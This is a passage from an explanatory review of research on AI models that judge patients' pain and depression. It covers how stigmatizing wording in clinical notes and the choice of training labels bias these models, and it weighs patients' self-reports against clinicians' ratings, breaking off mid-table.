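In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models released between April 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about four invented patients, one each with sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia. The researchers prepared 21 stigmatizing changes to each note, seven of each kind in this table.

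| Kind | Neutral wording | Stigmatizing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "poor effort with range of motion testing" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

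They then made versions with between 1 and 21 of these changes, some with only one kind of change and others with a mixture. Each version had 128 copies that differed in details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race, though the sickle cell patient was always Black.

The models chose one of four treatments for each patient, worth 0, 50, 50 or 100 points. For sickle cell pain, the non-opioid painkiller ketorolac earned 0 points, 4 mg of morphine or 1 mg of hydromorphone (a stronger opioid) each earned 50, and 4 mg of hydromorphone earned 100. For fibromyalgia, reminding the patient to follow their treatment earned 0 points by itself, 50 with either an offer of the drug pregabalin or completed forms for workplace accommodations, and 100 with both.

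All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted their decisions, and treatment scores fell further as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt lowered the scores most, followed closely by blame and maligning. Among the four conditions, scores fell most for fibromyalgia and least for sickle cell disease.

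The result for one sentence is the most relevant to real hospitals, because few notes there contain 21 such phrases. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined sections of outpatient notes in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* and found a median of about one stigmatizing term per 200 words in the sections that had any.

Wording also affected decisions far more than the patient's demographic details did, which fits the small differences in the vignette experiments on race and sex. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it compares as many as 21 changes of wording with a few demographic details. The large number of responses also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because the 128 copies of a note describe essentially the same case. The experiment shows how models respond to four patients, and the result might differ for another patient with fibromyalgia.

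Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia was affected most because no objective test confirms it, so models have little else to rely on when a note casts doubt on the patient. If so, other kinds of pain that tests cannot confirm would be affected too. But each condition had its own treatment options, so a drop of 20 points may mean different things for different conditions. The neutral fibromyalgia note also calls the patient "understandably frustrated", which is sympathetic and widens the contrast with the note that casts doubt.

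The drop for sickle cell disease may also be small because the note closely follows the one Goddu and colleagues used in 2018. That earlier note and discussions of its bias may have been in the models' training data.

### Asking whether the patient exaggerates

The models also answered a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes toward patients. Its items cover how much the clinician likes and respects the patient, whether the patient was frustrating to care for, and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff. Stigmatizing language made the total score more negative for every model and every condition. On this questionnaire, blame had the largest effect and doubt the smallest.

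In this experiment, the question about exaggeration comes closest to testing whether a model believes the patient's self-report. But the published results combine it with nine other items, most of which concern something else. Doubting language could therefore have strongly affected the answer about exaggeration and still had the smallest effect on the total.

Some of the notes also nearly contain the answers to the questionnaire. If a note calls a patient "noncompliant", it is reasonable for a model to predict that the patient will ignore medical advice. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representation of the patient is compromised even when the model recommends fair treatment, but questionnaire answers cannot establish this, and they did not examine the models' internal workings.

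### Changes in facts as well as wording

The neutral and stigmatizing notes differ in some facts, although the researchers say they changed only the subjective framing and kept all objective clinical details the same. Vital signs and laboratory results are identical, but "sometimes" needing more oxycodone became "frequently" overusing it. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year. The stigmatizing note omits this number, describes him as "narcotic dependent" and adds that he swore at a nurse. A doctor who fully believed that his pain was 10 out of 10 might still prescribe more cautiously after reading that he often overused opioids.

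Huang and colleagues never asked the models how much pain a patient was in, and treatment choices are a poor substitute for severity scores, as in the vignette experiments. If they had asked, the models might have repeated the 10 in the sickle cell note, as models often did with the pain ratings in Young and Matthews' cases. A more direct test would describe the pain without a number, change only the doubting phrases and ask for a score from 0 to 10. The planned study of veterans' records could also show whether models underestimate pain more often when a note contains doubting language.

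Models' treatment choices also depend on the list of options. In *Beyond Binary Audits*, Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) gave four models ten cases of pain after surgery, each with eight patient identities. The models could offer an opioid for one week, which an expert had marked as correct in every case, or for four weeks. When the researchers added a two-week option and "none of the above" without changing the patients, the proportion of correct answers fell by 21 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 86% to 59%. Huang and colleagues used the same options for neutral and stigmatizing notes, so the list cannot explain why their scores fell, but a different list might have changed the size of the drop.

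They also say that models "exacerbate" human biases, but they tested no humans. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four older models with 36 medical students. They rewrote patients' messages to sound more uncertain or more expressive, then asked both groups whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed tests or other resources. They conclude that models are more sensitive to style than people are.

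Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured stability with mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to the original message helps predict the answer to the rewritten one. Mutual information is zero for a model that recommends tests for everyone, even though its answer never changes. The models recommended resources almost every time and self-care almost never, so their mutual information on those questions would have been low however stable their answers were.

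### Reasoning longer and rewriting the note

Huang and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the effect. For each condition, they tested only the model whose treatment scores had fallen the most: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia. The results may therefore be worse than a typical model's.

The first remedy was to let the models reason at length before answering. In the main experiment, reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning reduced the drop in treatment scores, but scores still fell as the notes became more stigmatizing. For cirrhosis, the extra reasoning barely helped when the note contained the most stigmatizing language.

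Reasoning should help a model give more weight to objective findings, but these are often a poor guide to how much pain a patient has. The fibromyalgia patient's laboratory tests and scans, for example, are normal in both notes. A model can also reason carefully and still treat a clinician's doubt as evidence, since only the clinician has met the patient. Sometimes that would be correct, because some patients misremember or mislead. But clinicians usually underestimate pain, so a model that defers to their doubt will often repeat the error.

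The second remedy had the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then choose a treatment based on the rewrite. The instructions defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than longer reasoning, and neither remedy substantially improved the attitude scores.

The researchers' explanation is that models have trouble recognising stigmatizing language even though it influences them. Other evidence suggests that models can recognise at least some of it. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to find addiction-related stigmatizing language in intensive care notes, and it classified 97.2% of test notes correctly. However, the model was trained specifically for this task, and the most common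 terms in those notes were labels such as "alcohol abuse", which are probably easier to spot than "insists" used to convey doubt. Counting how many of the 21 stigmatizing phrases remained in the rewritten notes would test the explanation directly.

Missing information may be another reason. Someone who rewrites "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" can choose kinder words but cannot know that the patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year, or that the neutral note said "obvious distress" instead of "appears to be in distress". Even a perfect rewrite would therefore contain less evidence of pain than the neutral note.

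### Notes and summaries that models write

Another possible remedy is to have a model draft the note from a recording of the appointment. Zhou and colleagues compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the clinicians' final versions. Stigmatizing terms appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones. Clinicians removed at least one term from 3,307 sections but added at least one to 5,453.

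These percentages overstate how much of the language is stigmatizing, because the most common term was "control", which in many notes probably refers to something like blood pressure. The terms that clinicians added are more informative. Of these, 28% were "states" or "apparently", which can both suggest that a clinician is unsure whether to believe the patient.

Models can also introduce gender differences that are not in the original records. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took records of 617 older people receiving care in London, created a male and a female version of each, and had four models summarise both. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma described women's needs in milder or vaguer terms. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex",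 usually describing a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

Gemma's summaries for men and women differed by only about 5% in their total number of words about physical health, so most were probably similar for both sexes. The effect on an individual could still be serious. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but mentioned only "subsequent health complications" for the woman. Gemma very rarely invented diagnoses, so the differences came mainly from leaving out women's health problems.

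Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024, and Rickman did not test whether care workers would offer women less help after reading the summaries. But a second model judging how ill the woman was from her summary alone could not take the delirium into account.

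## Models trained on patients' reports and models trained on observers' ratings

A model's score depends on what the text reveals about the patient and on what developers trained the model to predict. Most of the models described so far followed a prompt, but developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on texts or images, each paired with a correct score called the label. The model learns the view of whoever supplied the labels, either patients or observers.

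If training minimises squared error, the ideal prediction for a piece of evidence $x$ is the average label among people with that evidence. For two models trained on the same evidence and the same scale, one with patients' labels and the other with clinicians', the predictions therefore differ by

$$f_{\text{patient}}(x) - f_{\text{clinician}}(x) = E[\text{self-report} - \text{clinician rating} \mid x]$$

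The right-hand side is the average difference between patients' and clinicians' ratings in cases that look like $x$. If clinicians rate back pain one point lower than patients do, a model trained on clinicians' ratings will also be one point low, and training it on more of them won't correct the error. Training on patients' ratings removes that error but doesn't give the model any more evidence to predict from. If two people write the same account but report pain of 4 and 8, the best prediction for both is 6.

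### Knee X-rays labelled with patients' pain

The founding example is a model that Pierson and colleagues published in 2021, which used images instead of language. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* takes it as its case study because they built it specifically to remedy a health disparity. Black Americans with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than White Americans with the condition, even when radiologists grade the damage on their X-rays as equally severe. Either the grade misses some of the damage, or the extra pain comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress. The grade, called Kellgren–Lawrence, runs from 0 to 4, and its developers based it on White British patients decades ago.

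The researchers used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Each person had also rated the pain in each knee on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a neural network on data from 2,877 of these people, mainly to predict their pain scores, and tested it on the other 1,295. To steer the network toward medically meaningful details, they also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for, so observers had some influence on what it learned.

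To see how much of the racial gap each measure of damage could account for, the researchers fitted

$$\text{pain} = a + g \times \text{Black} + s \times \text{severity}$$

where $g$ is the gap that remains between Black and other patients with equally severe damage. They fitted it once with the radiologists' grade as the severity and once with the network's prediction, then repeated the analysis for income and education.

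| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | After adjusting for radiologists' grade | After adjusting for network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

The network could have shrunk the racial gap by recognising race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients, who report more of it, without finding any damage that radiologists miss. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) cites the knee result as remarkable and discusses whether networks trained to detect disease also encode race. Pierson and colleagues showed that their network's score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income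 and education. The network therefore used more than race, but race could still have contributed to the 43%.

A second experiment is more informative because the researchers removed every Black patient from the training data, so the network could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The difference could come from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients' knees, or from race itself.

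The network was much less useful for measuring one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Given how widely the scores varied, its typical error would be about 15 points, compared with 16 if everyone were assigned the average score. A network of the same design trained to predict the radiologists' grade explained 87% of the variation in that grade. An X-ray contains nearly everything that determines the grade, because the radiologist looked at the same image, but only a little of what determines how much the knee hurts.

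A small improvement for individuals can still matter when a hospital decides who gets treatment. In a simulation, the researchers counted knees as potentially eligible for surgery if the patient reported severe pain and the damage was rated severe. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's score, while keeping the number of knees rated severe the same, raised the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%. The study didn't test whether surgery would help those additional patients.

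### Later research on knees

Few hospitals could train such a network on their own records. According to slides published by the National Academies about the study, X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation are easy to find, but X-rays paired with the patient's experience of pain are much harder.

Later models mostly predict other outcomes. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, covered 33 studies of models that predict how the disease will develop. Fourteen defined progression as structural damage, eight as surgery, two as worsening symptoms and nine as a combination. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, at 0.87, but the reviewers caution that surgery also depends on access to care. In Pierson and colleagues' data, Black patients had 0.78 times the odds of knee surgery, so a model trained on surgery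 records could learn to rate their need for it as lower.

Of the reviewed studies, 97% trained their models on the same collection of X-rays that Pierson and colleagues used, and only 27% tested them on outside data. Pierson and colleagues tested their method across the collection's five recruitment sites, training on four and testing on the fifth each time. On average, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. This is a good sign, but all five sites belonged to one research project and followed the same protocol.

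The radiologists' grade is also partly subjective. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* cites reliability between raters of 0.56 to 0.80. *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases* (2024) found no evidence of age or sex bias in software for knee osteoarthritis, and no significant difference in accuracy between the software and senior radiologists. But software that matches radiologists can still have any bias they share, such as overlooking a source of pain that is more common in one group.

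### Conversations labelled with users' questionnaires

*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* trains a language model on patients' own scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Researchers at Slingshot AI, which runs the mental health chatbot Ash, first posted the study in June 2026 and revised it in November. They used data from 3,953 users who had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages with Ash in the first week. They modified Qwen 3.5, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, so that it predicted a user's PHQ-9 total from their messages instead of writing a reply.

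On 422 users kept out of training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the self-reports and an average error of 3.98 points on the 27-point scale, compared with roughly five points if everyone had been assigned the group's average. At the usual threshold of 10, the AUC was 0.88, and the model correctly classified 92% of the people above the threshold and 64% of those below it. Its overall accuracy was about 87%, compared with about 80% for flagging everyone, since about 80% of the test users were above the threshold.

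Results varied a lot with severity. The last three columns are calculated from the study's counts.

| Self-reported depression | Users | Average error (points) | Correct level | Level too high | Level too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 6.4 | 3% | 97% | – |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 3.1 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 3.4 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 3.1 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
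| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 5.0 | 40% | – | 60% |

The model ranked people well, with an AUC of at least 0.80 at every threshold from 3 to 24, but its predicted scores were too close to the average of about 16. The researchers attribute its poor results for minimal depression to training data in which most users had high scores. That explains why the predictions centre on 16, but not why the model overestimates low scores and underestimates high ones.

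Compression is what we should expect from a model that has learned the average label for each kind of conversation. If the conversations account for a share $r^2$ of the variation in self-reports, the average prediction for someone who reported a score of $y$ is approximately

$$\text{mean} + r^2(y - \text{mean})$$

With a correlation of 0.67, $r^2$ is 0.45. On average, the model would predict about 20 for people who reported 24 and about 10 for people who reported 2. Stretching the predictions would restore the missing high and low scores, but it would also magnify the errors. To predict both high and low scores better, a model would need to extract more information from the conversations or receive information that the conversations lack.

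Timing limits that information, because the PHQ-9 covers the two weeks before a user answered it and the model read conversations from the week after. Some users may have felt different by then, or may have talked mainly about a particular problem.

The model also learned from scores produced by other models. Of the 5,524 users in the final training set, 2,413 (44%) had no questionnaire, so the researchers used these scores as labels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 supplied 521 of them, all below 10, because few real users had low scores. Earlier versions of the fine-tuned model supplied the rest. These labels are an observer's estimates, but the model was tested only against real self-reports. The same Qwen model trained only on questionnaires did almost as well, with an average error of 4.07 and a correlation of 0.64, so most of the final model's accuracy came from the users' own answers.

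### Questionnaires that contradict the conversation

The researchers suspected some of the model's errors came from careless questionnaire answers. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcripts and questionnaires of 750 users and asked it to look for evidence for and against each score. It judged that the conversation contradicted the score for 10% of users, and for 33% of those who reported minimal depression. A quarter of that group had answered 0 to every item, which could mean they had no symptoms or had clicked through the form.

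As with the Korean recordings, a contradiction between a questionnaire and a conversation doesn't show which is wrong, because someone who is coping well may still use a mental health app mainly to talk about their troubles. If developers deleted every questionnaire that conflicted with Claude's assessment, the remaining labels would match the conversations better, but the model would be trained on labels selected by Claude's assessment of which patients to believe.

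### People who stop answering

Slingshot AI's researchers want to estimate depression when users don't complete questionnaires. They cite an analysis of eight remote health studies with more than 100,000 participants, half of whom dropped out within 5.5 days. In another study they cite, people who were more depressed at the start were more likely to leave early, and people who didn't improve stopped filling in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, sooner than people who improved. The remaining questionnaires therefore made recovery look more common than it was.

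A model could fill some of these gaps, but it was trained only on people who answered. Most Ash users did not complete the PHQ-9. If people who skip it feel worse than people who write similar messages but do answer it, the model will score those who skip it too low. Testing on the 422 users can't detect this error because all of them had completed the questionnaire. Recalibrating with a few dozen local questionnaires has the same limitation unless the clinic can get answers from some of the people who usually decline.

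The study also tested only one score per user, so it did not show whether the model can detect someone getting worse. The researchers acknowledge that the model's average error is close to the five-point change that clinicians usually consider meaningful. They all work for Slingshot AI and hold equity in it, and the company has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring.

Self-report labels also don't guarantee that a model works equally well for everyone. The Slingshot AI paper cites a model trained on White participants to predict depression from Facebook posts. Its predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.39 for other White participants but only 0.13 for Black participants. As with the knee X-rays, a model needs labels from the people whose suffering it will judge.

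### Interviews labelled with clinicians' ratings

In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a model on observers' ratings instead. They recorded 65 interviews based on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, in German or Swiss German, with 44 patients in Zurich who all had current or past suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Two raters independently scored each item from 0 to 6 and agreed on a joint score when they differed by more than a point. The researchers left out apparent sadness, which depends on seeing the patient, and trained a small German BERT model to predict the other nine scores from the interview passages about each symptom.

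Training cut errors by a reported 75% when a prediction counts as wrong only if it misses by more than one point, and by 30% when only exact matches count as correct. Both reductions are relative to an untrained version of the model that gave every patient a 0 on every item. The trained model matched the clinicians' score exactly 35% to 49% of the time, depending on the item, and came within a point 79% to 88% of the time. Its average error was 0.83 points, compared with 1.70 for always giving the item's average score.

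Even that comparison favours the model. Some scores were rare among the patients, so the researchers added 61 invented interviews, written by themselves or with ChatGPT, to spread the scores more evenly. A more even spread makes guessing the average less accurate. The invented interviews were also in the test data, where the correct answer was the score the writer meant to portray. The researchers also did not keep each patient's two interviews together when they divided the data, so the model could be tested on a patient whose other interview was in its training data.

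Weber and colleagues' German model halved the error of an average guess, while the Ash model reduced it by only about a fifth. This difference doesn't mean that the German model is better at judging how patients feel, because criterion contamination inflates its apparent accuracy. Its input was the same answers that the clinicians had just rated, much as the network trained on radiologists' grades was given the X-rays that the radiologists had graded. The Ash model had to predict answers that people gave before the conversation began.

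A more direct comparison would train the same model twice on the same interviews, once with clinicians' ratings and once with patients' ratings of the same symptoms. Comparing the two sets of predictions would show which statements patients and clinicians interpret differently. Neither research team collected both kinds of rating.

### Writers' own labels for their emotions

Research on emotions does have both kinds of label for the same text. Developers usually train software to recognise emotions using posts labelled by outside readers, which assumes that readers can tell what the writer meant to express. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested that assumption with 729 social media posts by 123 Americans. The people who wrote the posts selected every emotion they had expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral".

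Six people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and averaged the results across emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Author's emotions found | Chosen emotions that matched the author's | F1 |
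|---|---|---|---|
| Readers similar to the author | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Readers different from the author | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |

The models found more of the authors' emotions, but the emotions they named were no more likely to be correct than those named by readers who resembled the author. Part of the models' lead may come from the voting, because they agreed with each other more than the human readers did, so more of their choices were kept by majority vote. The readers who resembled the author also did at least as well as the models on sadness and grief, the emotions closest to suffering.

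Readers similar to the author did slightly better than dissimilar ones, which suggests that shared experience helps. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no difference, so demographic labels apparently give a model little of what a similar reader knows. Telling a model to answer as the patient likewise barely changed depression scores.

For these labels, the writers described what a post expressed rather than what they had felt. They sometimes did this up to a year after writing the post, and Li and colleagues suspect that some answered carelessly. Asking what the writers had felt would probably have produced even less agreement, since people can leave feelings out of a post.

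The researchers also read the posts on which the labels agreed or disagreed most. Readers and models did best when the author used explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on many posts from Reddit discussions, where the rest of the conversation was missing. A developer could fix that by supplying the whole discussion. Other posts gave no sign of what the author had in mind. One person introduced a pet dove by name and species, with a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Many others wrote in emotional language but chose "neutral". A model trained on authors' own labels could learn how often people who write this way call themselves neutral, but someone would have to ask a particular author to find out whether that author does.

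## Whose judgment should be the target

A developer who wants a model to score suffering has to decide whose judgment it should reproduce. The choice depends on what the score should measure and who has better evidence of it.

### The case for the patient's report

A widely accepted definition of pain favours the patient's judgment. In its 2020 revision, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), a professional body for researchers and clinicians, defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains that the drafters wanted to define pain from the perspective of the person who has it wherever possible. A note to the definition reads: "A person's report of an experience as pain should be respected."

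An earlier draft of the note said that others should accept the report as well as respect it, but the final version mentions only respect. Most people who commented on the draft note during a public consultation liked it, but a minority worried that some patients misrepresent their pain for gain, such as a legal settlement. *The revised International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*, a supplement on the consultation, quotes one respondent who thought that always accepting a patient's report might be wise for a pain clinician but would be "incredibly naive" for a judge or an employer.

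Even with the stronger wording, a developer would not know what score a model should give. The note covers only whether someone is in pain, so a clinician can accept that a patient is in pain and still doubt that the pain is a 9. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the drafters consulted, also distinguished what being in pain is from how to tell that someone is in pain. If pain is an experience, a score should measure that experience. A self-report is usually the best evidence of it, because nobody else has the experience, but the report can be wrong.

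There is also a moral argument for believing patients. In a 2007 book, the philosopher Miranda Fricker described epistemic injustice as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". One form, testimonial injustice, occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility.

Carel and Kidd (2014), in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare*, apply this idea to patients. They describe a woman who has just given birth and tells the doctor stitching her that it really hurts. When she asks whether he is using anaesthetic, he says there is no need because he is nearly finished. In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (2016), they add that stereotypes such as "the moaner" and "the drama queen" can lead clinicians to discount what ill people say about their experience. If a clinician believes that "patients like this always exaggerate" and so records 5 for a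 patient who reports 9, the clinician wrongs that patient even if the treatment stays the same. A model trained on such ratings could underrate many more patients in the same way.

Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen object in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2025) that nobody has measured how common this injustice is. They also offer another reading of the childbirth case. If only one stitch remained, injecting an anaesthetic would have hurt more than finishing, so the doctor may have believed the woman and only failed to explain himself. On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires prejudice about who the speaker is, so an honest mistake doesn't qualify.

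The objection is fair, and it also applies to the research on clinicians' ratings, which shows that professionals usually underestimate pain but not that prejudice is the cause. However, this does little to defend clinicians' ratings as a target for models, because a score that is two points too low is equally inaccurate whether it came from prejudice or an honest mistake.

Bortolotti (2025), in *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*, argues that clinicians can discount a patient's report, but should explore it first, and should need stronger reasons to challenge what people say about their own feelings. In one recorded conversation, a young man called Robert told an emergency mental health practitioner that he felt miserable. The practitioner replied that his expression varied and that he smiled, so there must be times when he clearly wasn't miserable.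 The practitioner treated the smile as evidence against Robert's report without asking him about it. Robert left with advice to visit a self-help website and continue seeing his university's counsellors. He later returned to the emergency department twice, once with suicidal thoughts and once after an overdose. Bortolotti acknowledges that better listening might not have prevented this.

Critics of this approach, whom Bortolotti quotes, describe a suicidal patient who denies a recent attempt despite a nearly toxic blood level of acetaminophen (paracetamol) and neck marks that suggest hanging. A clinician should doubt the denial because there is physical evidence of the event, but no blood test can show that someone who reports pain of 9 feels only 5.

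### The case for an outside rating

Two people who both rate their pain 9 may not feel the same pain, which is one reason to want an outside rating. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) applied heat of 48°C to 101 healthy volunteers, whose average ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10. Some of this spread could come from how people use the scale. One person might reserve 10 for torture, while another gives it to the worst pain they have had so far. A model trained on their answers would learn these rating habits along with any real differences in pain.

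Hoeppli and colleagues argue that the ratings mostly reflect real differences in how much pain people felt. The volunteers who gave high ratings did not differ from the others in anxiety, depression or catastrophizing. Those who gave low ratings needed a larger rise in temperature above 43°C before they reliably reported more pain, as we would expect if they felt less. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers measured sensitivity to temperature with the same ratings. Someone who felt the rise but gave every mild pain a number near zero could produce the same pattern.

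An observer cannot easily correct for these habits. Even brain scans that distinguished heat of 47°C from 48°C within the same person did not show which people reported more pain.

Comparing patients' ratings with their own earlier ones removes the effect of any consistent rating habit, but people's standards can change between ratings. Researchers call this change response shift. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, the term dates from a 1979 study of training meant to make people less dogmatic. Interviews suggested that the training had helped, but participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, apparently because they had begun to judge themselves more strictly.

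*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rates his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decides the 8 should have been a 6. His improvement is three points by his original ratings but only one by his current standard. This change in how someone uses the numbers is called recalibration. Patients can also change how much weight they give to different parts of their health, or what they think a term covers. For example, someone in treatment for depression might learn that poor sleep is a symptom and start to count it.

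*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies that looked for response shift. Of these, 130 found at least one instance, but only 16% of the 4,868 effects tested showed it. Recalibration was typically 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. If pain ratings varied as much as those of the emergency patients described earlier, that would be 0.6 to 0.9 points out of ten, slightly less than the smallest difference that matters clinically.

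A common way to detect recalibration is to ask patients after treatment to re-rate how they felt before it. The new rating may not be more accurate, since it depends on memory. Clinicians' standards can also drift, which is why the clinicians in the ADAPTS study had weekly calibration checks.

Another argument for observers is that some patients play down their symptoms or fail to notice a change. *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression* states that older people with depression tend to report milder symptoms than observers see. It adds that, in common clinical experience, people with chronic depression are slower than their clinicians to notice improvement. Self-reports would then understate symptoms in older patients and overstate them in recovering patients, so no single correction would work for both.

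These comparisons assume the observer is correct, as did the psychiatrists who sided with a model against patients' questionnaires. That assumption is more reasonable for some symptoms than for others. A night nurse may know better than a patient how long the patient slept, and weighing a patient can show weight loss, but no observer has comparable evidence of how much despair or pain someone feels.

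Patients may also have reasons to overstate their suffering, such as compensation or access to a drug. Carel and Kidd point out that clinicians sometimes believe patients too readily, as with people who feign illness. Suspicious cases are worth investigating, but the possibility of overstatement is a poor reason to lower everyone's score. Suppose that one in ten patients who report 9 actually feel 5 and the rest feel 9. Scoring them all 9 gives an average error of 0.4 points, and scoring them all 5 gives an average error of 3.6. The lower score would be more accurate only if more than half were overstating. Scoring the patient's written account instead of the number wouldn't solve the problem, because people can exaggerate in words too.

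Finally, drug trials often treat clinician scales as the standard. Vail and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration relies mainly on these scales to judge antidepressants, and they cite evidence that clinicians' ratings show larger and more reliable treatment effects than self-reports. But larger effects are not necessarily more accurate. *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* compared the benefits that clinicians and patients reported. The gap was 0.20 standard deviations in trials that did not clearly blind clinicians to who had received therapy, about twice the gap in trials that did. Clinicians' expectations may therefore have raised some ratings, although the 0.20 estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

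Researchers still have good reasons to use clinician scales in trials, because trained raters apply the same rules to every patient and the results are comparable with those of earlier trials. If a model checks or replaces those raters, researchers should label its output as an estimate of the rating a clinician would give.

### Patients who cannot report and patients who report less

Infants, sedated patients and some people with dementia cannot rate their pain. According to the notes to the 2020 definition, being unable to communicate does not rule out pain. The drafters considered describing pain as something a person perceives as tissue damage, but critics warned that this could exclude newborns and people with severe intellectual disabilities. Singer and colleagues suggested adding a list of verbal, physiological, behavioural and neural signs of pain.

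For these patients, an observer's judgment of such signs has to substitute for a self-report. But dementia varies in severity, so a clinician should check whether a person can answer before relying on signs alone.

Some patients cannot report how they feel, so a model trained on self-reports has no labels from them, and researchers have no self-reports to check its scores against. The notes on a sedated patient may also contain no complaints of pain, and a model that reads them might then score the pain too low, as o3-mini did with symptoms that a conversation had not covered. For such patients, a model should be able to answer that the text is not enough to judge.

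Observers can also assume more suffering than people report. People with serious disabilities often rate their quality of life higher than outsiders expect, which researchers call the disability paradox. Outsiders may think mainly about what the person has lost and overlook what they still enjoy or have learned to do differently. Response shift may also contribute. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies of people's health, found that patients judged their current health by comparing it with their own earlier health or with that of sicker people.

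It is hard to tell how much of a high rating comes from a changed standard and how much from a life that is going well. Either way, a model trained on outsiders' guesses would probably overstate how badly these people's lives are going, and a model trained on their own ratings would score their suffering lower. Using patients' own reports can lower pain scores too, as it would for the women with breast cancer who reported no pain although clinicians had recorded some.

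However, quality of life and pain are different things. A woman who uses a wheelchair might rate her life 8 out of 10 and her back pain 7. A model should not lower the pain score because she is happy. Her happiness is also not a reason to withdraw support, since it may depend on the wheelchair and the people who help her.

### A patient reports 9 and the clinician writes 5

Suppose a woman lying quietly in bed two days after an operation says her pain is 9 out of 10. The clinician thinks she looks comfortable and writes 5. No scan or blood test can settle which number is closer to what she feels, but we can compare the errors different models would make under different assumptions.

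| What she feels | Model predicts her number (9) | Model predicts the clinician's (5) | Average of the two (7) | Model asks her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain of 9, and she lies still because moving hurts | Correct | 4 too low | 2 too low | Correct |
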